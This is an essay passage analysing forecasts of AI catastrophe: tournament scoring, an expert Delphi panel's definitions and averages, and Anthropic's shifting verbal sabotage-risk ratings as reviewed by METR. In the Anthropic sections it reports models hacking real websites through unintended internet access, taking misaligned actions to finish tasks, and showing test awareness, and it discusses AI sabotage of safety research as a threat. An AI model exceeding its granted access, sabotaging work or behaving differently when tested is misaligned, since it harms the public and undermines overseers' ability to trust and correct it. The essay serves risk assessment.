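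The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which gave the best scores to participants who most closely predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters. The best scorers gave lower risks. The top five AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But reciprocal scoring may reward people for knowing their colleagues. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

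The experts were not a representative sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI causing human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

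Another reader pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that it probably affected experts and superforecasters less. If it affected them even slightly, the extinction figures in the table depend partly on how the institute asked the question.

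### Scoring the short-term questions

By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
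| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend on how fast language models improve, so the true figure is much lower.

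Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

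Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that did not happen, and a rule that never predicts a catastrophe scores very well until one occurs. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

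Other records also show forecasters underestimating AI, at least until recently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues used in their pilot.

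### A trial that surprised forecasters the other way

In 2026 forecasters turned out to have overestimated AI on a question much closer to the pandemic risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many of the novices would complete all three core tasks.

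| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five novices succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a slight benefit from AI. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, about one trial in ten would produce four successes or fewer. But the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, though with so few forecasters, the differences between their groups were not statistically significant.

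A model can match virologists on the written virology test without making beginners any better at lab work, which is what the trial measured. If the experts in the 2025 study arrived at 1.5% by assuming that a high test score meant a lot of practical help, they overestimated the risk from models of that generation. The trial does not show how much the stronger models released since then would help.

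Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's baseline, although o3 had matched the virologists months before. The forecasters and the question differed slightly between the studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the conditional forecasts had predicted experts' reactions well, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. McCaslin and colleagues want to check whether people change their estimates as they said they would as the study's own questions are resolved, starting in 2030.

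Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median answer was 0.7%. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

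### From short-term accuracy to long-term risk

Short-term scores can show whose estimates for 2100 to trust only if they reflect skill more than luck, and if that skill carries over from questions about next year's benchmarks to unprecedented events. Accurate forecasters must also give different long-term estimates from inaccurate ones, because otherwise knowing who is accurate would not affect which estimate to use.

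In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill might still carry over. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score and could hide a real link, and the score combines questions on subjects as different as hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks. But so far the record gives no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones. Parry and colleagues also found only a small difference. Their 15 most accurate forecasters had put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

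Superforecasters' answers to a survey after the tournament limit how far one can argue, from the AI questions alone, that they underestimated AI and therefore its danger. Hadshar reports what participants said when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
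|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Any extinction, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If the benchmark results convinced the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, their own answers imply that their estimate would rise only to about 1%, half the experts' unconditional estimate. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists. The benchmark questions don't test any of the points the teams had argued over: whether an AI could reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to, and whether humans would give it control of critical systems.

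Larger records do not fill the gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions with known answers. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas and covered periods of years at most. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the abilities they have yet to prove.

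The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

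## A panel of 272 experts on catastrophic AI harm

The forecasters who considered an AI-assisted epidemic were all thinking of a large number of deaths. In late 2025, researchers asked a bigger panel how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause "catastrophic" harm, which could mean deaths, lost money, lost privacy or the end of democracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 272 experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The experts answered in numbers, which avoided the ambiguity of words like "likely", but they could still disagree about what counted as "catastrophic".

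### How the panel answered

Saeri and colleagues invited people from conference lists, publications and referrals, and let experts nominate themselves on a public form. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About 4% worked for a leading AI company.

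The 24 risks come from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. The risks range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" was putting its probability at 20%. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined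 different policies.

This was a Delphi study, with a first round in September 2025 and chances for experts to revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The published results give a single average for each risk, not one for each round, so they do not show whether the exchange brought the experts closer together. One expert raised their scores for competition between developers after reading the comments, reasoning that many severe scenarios could start with companies cutting corners on safety. Another wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates. The survey form was pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Because 58 people dropped out along the way, an average could also have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

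### The main results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The percentages are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
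| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study. The experts expected mitigations to lower the average severity of every risk, but they still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. PPC Land reports that environmental harm was at 17% without mitigations, so the experts expected mitigations to help about half as much with environmental harm as with dangerous capabilities.

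These five risks have the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5. They are not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents them that way. AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals, had about a 17% chance of causing one, more than false information. An average can hide the worst outcomes. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophic harm (level 5) and an 80% chance of substantial harm (level 3) averages 3.4, and so does a risk with a 40% chance of severe harm (level 4), a 60% chance of substantial harm, and no chance of catastrophe. The top five averages lie between 3.44 and 3.49, too close together for their order to mean much.

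### What counts as catastrophic

The experts had a table that defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harm could be, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, "global democratic collapse", or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible, so a risk counted as catastrophic if it reached that level for any one of the ten.

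The ten thresholds differ greatly in severity. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, about a hundredth of what American regulators usually assume. The thresholds also put human extinction on the same level as both of these losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

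The financial threshold is probably the most problematic part of the definition. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, that would count as a catastrophe, even if society were flourishing. The table describes a financial catastrophe as "economic collapse" but starts the range at $100 billion, which the world economy could lose without collapsing. Experts who took "economic collapse" literally would give a much lower probability than those who used the dollar figure.

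The experts also had to decide whether to add up small losses. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably because $20 billion a year comes to $100 billion over five years. That expert would have considered the catastrophe nearly certain, while someone who pictured a single disaster could reasonably have put the probability at 2%. Both answers would have gone into the same kind of average.

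Forecasts of ordinary cybercrime show how easily cumulative losses could pass the threshold. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progressed slowly. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. Many of those crimes would happen without AI, but an expert who attributed 60% of the losses to AI would count American cybercrime alone as a catastrophe.

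Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. After the change, no level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panel member asked where to put them. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

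The experts did not give separate probabilities for each kind of harm, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% concerns deaths. Axios opened with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gave the definition further down. The 21.5% is also the chance that dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe, not the chance that AI will acquire them.

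*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, put the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds" in a heading. The frameworks Saeri and colleagues cite for this are American dam safety guidelines, which mainly concern deaths. A 10% chance of killing a million people would be intolerable by those standards, but they are little help in judging a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

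### Do eighteen risks at 10% add up?

Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%. But if the risks overlap completely, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does, the chance of at least one is the same as the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5% using the panel's averages.

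Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts thought a catastrophe probable, because they did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one and they expect the risks to be correlated. At least two of the catastrophes must be able to happen together, because 18 risks of 10% add up to 180%. A common cause could bring the chance of at least one catastrophe close to its lower limit of 10%. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI development goes badly wrong, and that each of the 18 catastrophes then has an independent 40% chance of happening but can't happen otherwise. Each has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is only about 25%.

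The calculation therefore does not prove that the panel believed in an 85% chance of catastrophe, or that its answers contradict each other. But to be consistent, each expert must put the chance of any AI catastrophe at least as high as their highest probability for a single risk. An expert who gave one risk 20% could not consistently put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 5%.

The minimum might not hold for the whole panel, since different experts rated different risks. Only 120 of the 272 rated dangerous capabilities. In the extreme case that the other 152 had all said 0%, the full panel's average would have been 9.5%.

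Risks with overlapping definitions provide a stricter test. "Dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) covers mass harm from abilities such as hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. It should therefore include most catastrophes from AI weapons and cyberattacks (21%) and from misalignment (about 17%). If it includes all of them, the chance of both kinds happening must be at least 21 + 17 − 21.5 = 16.5%. Nearly every misalignment catastrophe would then have to come with one in which people deliberately used AI as a weapon, which is hard to believe.

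The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The intervals are wide, and a misaligned system could do $100 billion of damage without any of the listed abilities. But the experts probably pictured different events under each heading. The researchers could have checked this by asking every expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, and then the share due to each cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in its survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause as well as from AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. These medians are consistent in that the AI figure is lower than the overall one. The institute also calculated the share of the overall risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress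 and about 30% with slow progress. The experts still disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial on their own.

### A higher threshold and a lower one

The institute kept the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which works out at over 800 million deaths within five years. These are the median expert's forecasts for one caused by AI:

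| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Even assuming rapid progress, the 1% estimate for 2030 is about a twentieth of the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the institute's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher and its definition excludes financial loss. Anyone who quotes either figure as "the chance of an AI catastrophe" therefore needs to include the definition of catastrophe it uses.

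The institute also asked a question closer to the Delphi study's, about the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters apparently gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by the end of 2050, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) of such an event by 2031.

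Fifty deaths are far more likely than a million, so if both groups of experts had the same beliefs, the Delphi panel's figures should be lower than 16%. Instead, the panel gave 21.5% to one risk alone, over a slightly shorter period. The panel could count harms such as lost privacy, and some members added up many small losses, whereas the institute asked about a single event. The institute also reports medians, which a few very high answers barely affect, while Saeri and colleagues report means. The Delphi panel may also have been more worried. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

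Saeri and colleagues note that their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For a figure of 21.5%, that range runs from about 2% to 100%.

### Sceptics and worriers on the same question

A precise definition does not make experts agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's project in April and May 2023, in which 11 "sceptical" and 11 "concerned" participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The project defined this as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

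Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take more notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them.

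The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

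Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best questions due for an answer by 2030 was whether testers will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so a survey with only this question would have understated how much they disagreed.

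### What the average of a divided panel means

Averaging the two groups' final medians gives about 10%, which matches neither group's view. The average also depends on the decision to recruit 11 people for each side. With nine sceptics for every concerned expert and no change in anyone's views, the same method would give about 2%.

The experts on the Delphi panel disagreed more than a reader might infer from its 95% intervals. A 95% interval for an average shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It gets narrower as more experts join, even if they disagree as much as before. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 experts rated the risk, and the interval extends about 6.2 percentage points either side of their average. This implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 6.2 / 1.96 × √84, or 29 percentage points.

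An average of 21% with a spread this large is possible only if many answers were low and a few were very high. Suppose four-fifths of the experts said 5% and the rest said 85%. The average would be 21% and the interval about 14–28%, almost the same as the published one, but the median would be 5%. The real answers were surely more varied, but Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe, even though they typically expected substantial harm.

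Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the spread in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average shows neither, so it would be more helpful to report what share of the 272 experts put the probability of a catastrophe below 1% and what share put it above 50%. Others can calculate these shares from the data Saeri and colleagues have published.

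The results depend as much on who answers as on how researchers combine the answers. Saeri and colleagues know of 826 people who were invited, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panel members came through the public form or professional networks. If the 163 gave a risk 21% on average, and the 663 who did not take part would have given it 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. Nobody knows what the 663 think, and they may have just been busy. But Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that those who rated only their own specialities may be especially worried about those risks. The panel members were also not proven forecasters, and in the 2022 tournament the experts estimated much higher risks than the superforecasters did.

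Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its probability estimates. A risk can still rank higher because the experts who rated it were gloomier. One question avoided this problem by asking all 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked twentieth for severity.

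Some disagreements about probability matter little for policy. A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That is a good argument for cheap safeguards. But if a measure is so costly that it makes sense only when the risk is above 5%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and averaging them would hide the need to choose between them.

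## Anthropic's risk ratings in words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates the risks from its own models in words such as "very low", whereas the Delphi panel gave percentages. The summaries of Anthropic's reports do not give the probabilities these words stand for. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low". Readers could tell that it had become more worried, but not whether its estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

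### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic's rating originally covered the risk of sabotage, and first appeared in a pilot report written as practice for more capable models (Anthropic, 2025). An AI model working inside a company or government might, without anyone telling it to, tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as by altering the results of safety research.

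| Date | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also found it much more capable than earlier ones and gave it more work to do on its own.

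Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the change in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) describes one set of these incidents. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. According to Webull, Anthropic also said it had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

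Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, still thought its main argument supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

### Whether doubt should raise a rating

Anthropic's explanation seems to mix likelihood with analytic confidence, which American intelligence analysts have to keep separate. But doubts about an argument can be a good reason to raise a probability, especially a very small one.

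Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 50 (2%) if it has a serious flaw. Someone who is 95% sure the argument is sound should put the risk at 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. If the incidents reduce their confidence to 80%, the risk almost quadruples to about 0.41%, even though the risk if the argument is sound is still 1 in 10,000. In both cases, more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the chance that the argument has a serious flaw.

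So Anthropic had a good reason to raise the rating. But "very low" may have meant only the risk if the argument was sound, while "low" includes the chance that it wasn't. If so, the earlier ratings were too low from the start, and part of the change in August is a correction.

Mowshowitz agrees with "low" and points out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen anything else. It had already rated one part of the total risk, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

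### What the words describe

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did not use a number because they did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for the team to agree on a precise probability. They say they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below some level fixed in advance.

A team that can't agree on one number could still publish its members' highest and lowest estimates. Kent's Board also agreed on a phrase in 1951, but its members turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80% by it. Anthropic's team may have been much closer to agreement, but readers can't tell from "very low" how close.

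Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts a number on severity. It focuses on sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising the odds by 50% or more. The size of this relative increase depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A 50% increase adds 10 percentage points to the first figure and 0.06 percentage points to the second. "Very low" could therefore describe very different amounts of added risk. If sabotage on this scale has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the concerned group's risk. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it adds about 1 in 17 million to the sceptics'.

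The definition of the threat has also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", and they were still excluded in August. Excluding a cause of harm should by itself lower the risk, so the real increase since February may be larger than the increase in the ratings.

Even the meaning of "risk" may have shifted. The pilot report's "risk of misaligned autonomous actions" sounds like a probability. In August, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic defined risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It split this harm by type of misalignment and broke each type down into three factors:

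> risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic then described the factors in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These are as hard to multiply as the words on the UK yardstick. The resulting rating also describes expected harm, so "low" could mean a small chance of an enormous catastrophe or a larger chance of a lesser one.

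### "Low" before it meant "higher"

The step from "very low" to "low" is informative only if people had kept the two terms apart, and they had not. In February, Anthropic gave four ratings:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
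| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Just below the table, Anthropic described all four risks as "low". The same month, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) shortened the sabotage rating to "low, but not negligible". Anyone who remembered that article in August would have thought the rating had stayed about the same.

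METR, which tests AI agents, also used both terms in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed in the summary that the sabotage risk is "low" and in the main text that it is "very low".

Anthropic fears that automated research and development, in which AI does scientists' work, could speed up a field such as weapons design or AI itself so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control. It rated this risk "very low" in February and, according to Webull, "low" in August, with less confidence than before. The new word alone does not show that anything changed, because the text of the February report had also called the risk "low", so this may not be a one-step rise like the one for misalignment.

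### METR agrees with the rating but not the evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings, with access to some unpublished material, and agreed with each of them. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made some results less reliable. It was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

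In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) showed a wider gap between rating and evidence. Models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

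Sixteen employees who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 0.1%. METR proposed adding a "Very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, which it considered closer to what "very low" means. It also suggested letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received of these conversations, but noted that people may feel less free to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

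METR also thought Anthropic had asked about too extreme a case. If AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction of the research, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from the claim itself:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
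| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a research field. The lack of such reports is decent evidence about what the model can do, because somebody would probably have noticed quite soon if it could do the work of a whole field. A few months without a catastrophe, by contrast, would show very little about the chance of one.

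METR's review confirmed Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. An intelligence analyst could say that METR gave the same likelihood as Anthropic but had a different basis for confidence. Someone who saw only the two ratings would think that the review had confirmed the case too. The difference matters for the next model, because Anthropic will not have months of public use as evidence when it decides whether to release that model.

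Even on likelihood, Anthropic and METR may have agreed only in their wording, because neither gave a number for the risk of catastrophe. METR could have meant anything below 1 in 100 and Anthropic something nearer 1 in 10,000, a difference of up to a factor of 100. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, although it did not remove anything.

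### One in 100 and one in 10,000

Adopting one of the official scales would not have helped Anthropic much, because none of them has separate terms for 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The designers divided the scales by percentage points, but expected harm rises in proportion to probability. The top of the British range for "likely", 75%, is 1.4 times the bottom, 55%. "Remote chance" runs from almost zero to 5%, so one probability in that range can be a hundred or a million times another. Most AI catastrophe risks that assessors call small fall in this band.

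Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and a government values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do. The government is considering a $5 billion safeguard that would halve the risk.

| | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths prevented by the safeguard | 5,000 | 50 |
| Value of preventing them | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
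| Value divided by cost | 10 | 0.1 |

The safeguard is well worth its cost in the first case but not in the second, and a government that knows only that the risk is "very low" cannot tell which case it is in.

A company could also truthfully rate the risk of each release "very low" and still run a substantial risk over many releases. If it releases two generations of models a year for ten years, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is about 0.2%.

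Anthropic wrote in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", given that the risks are low. If "low" covers both columns of the table, readers can't check this claim, because it would take much larger benefits to outweigh 10,000 expected deaths than 100.

### The case for leaving out the number

There is hardly any data from which to calculate such a number. No AI model has caused a catastrophe by sabotage, and nobody has shown that experts can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Staff answers might also depend on whether Anthropic asked for odds or percentages, as the public's answers did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

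A team may also know that a risk has risen without knowing how large it is. The rating "very low, but higher than for previous models" conveys this. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining how and why its ratings had changed, which the CIA failed to do in its May 1951 review on Yugoslavia. However, such comparisons are reliable only if each report defines the threat in the same way and uses the words with the same meaning.

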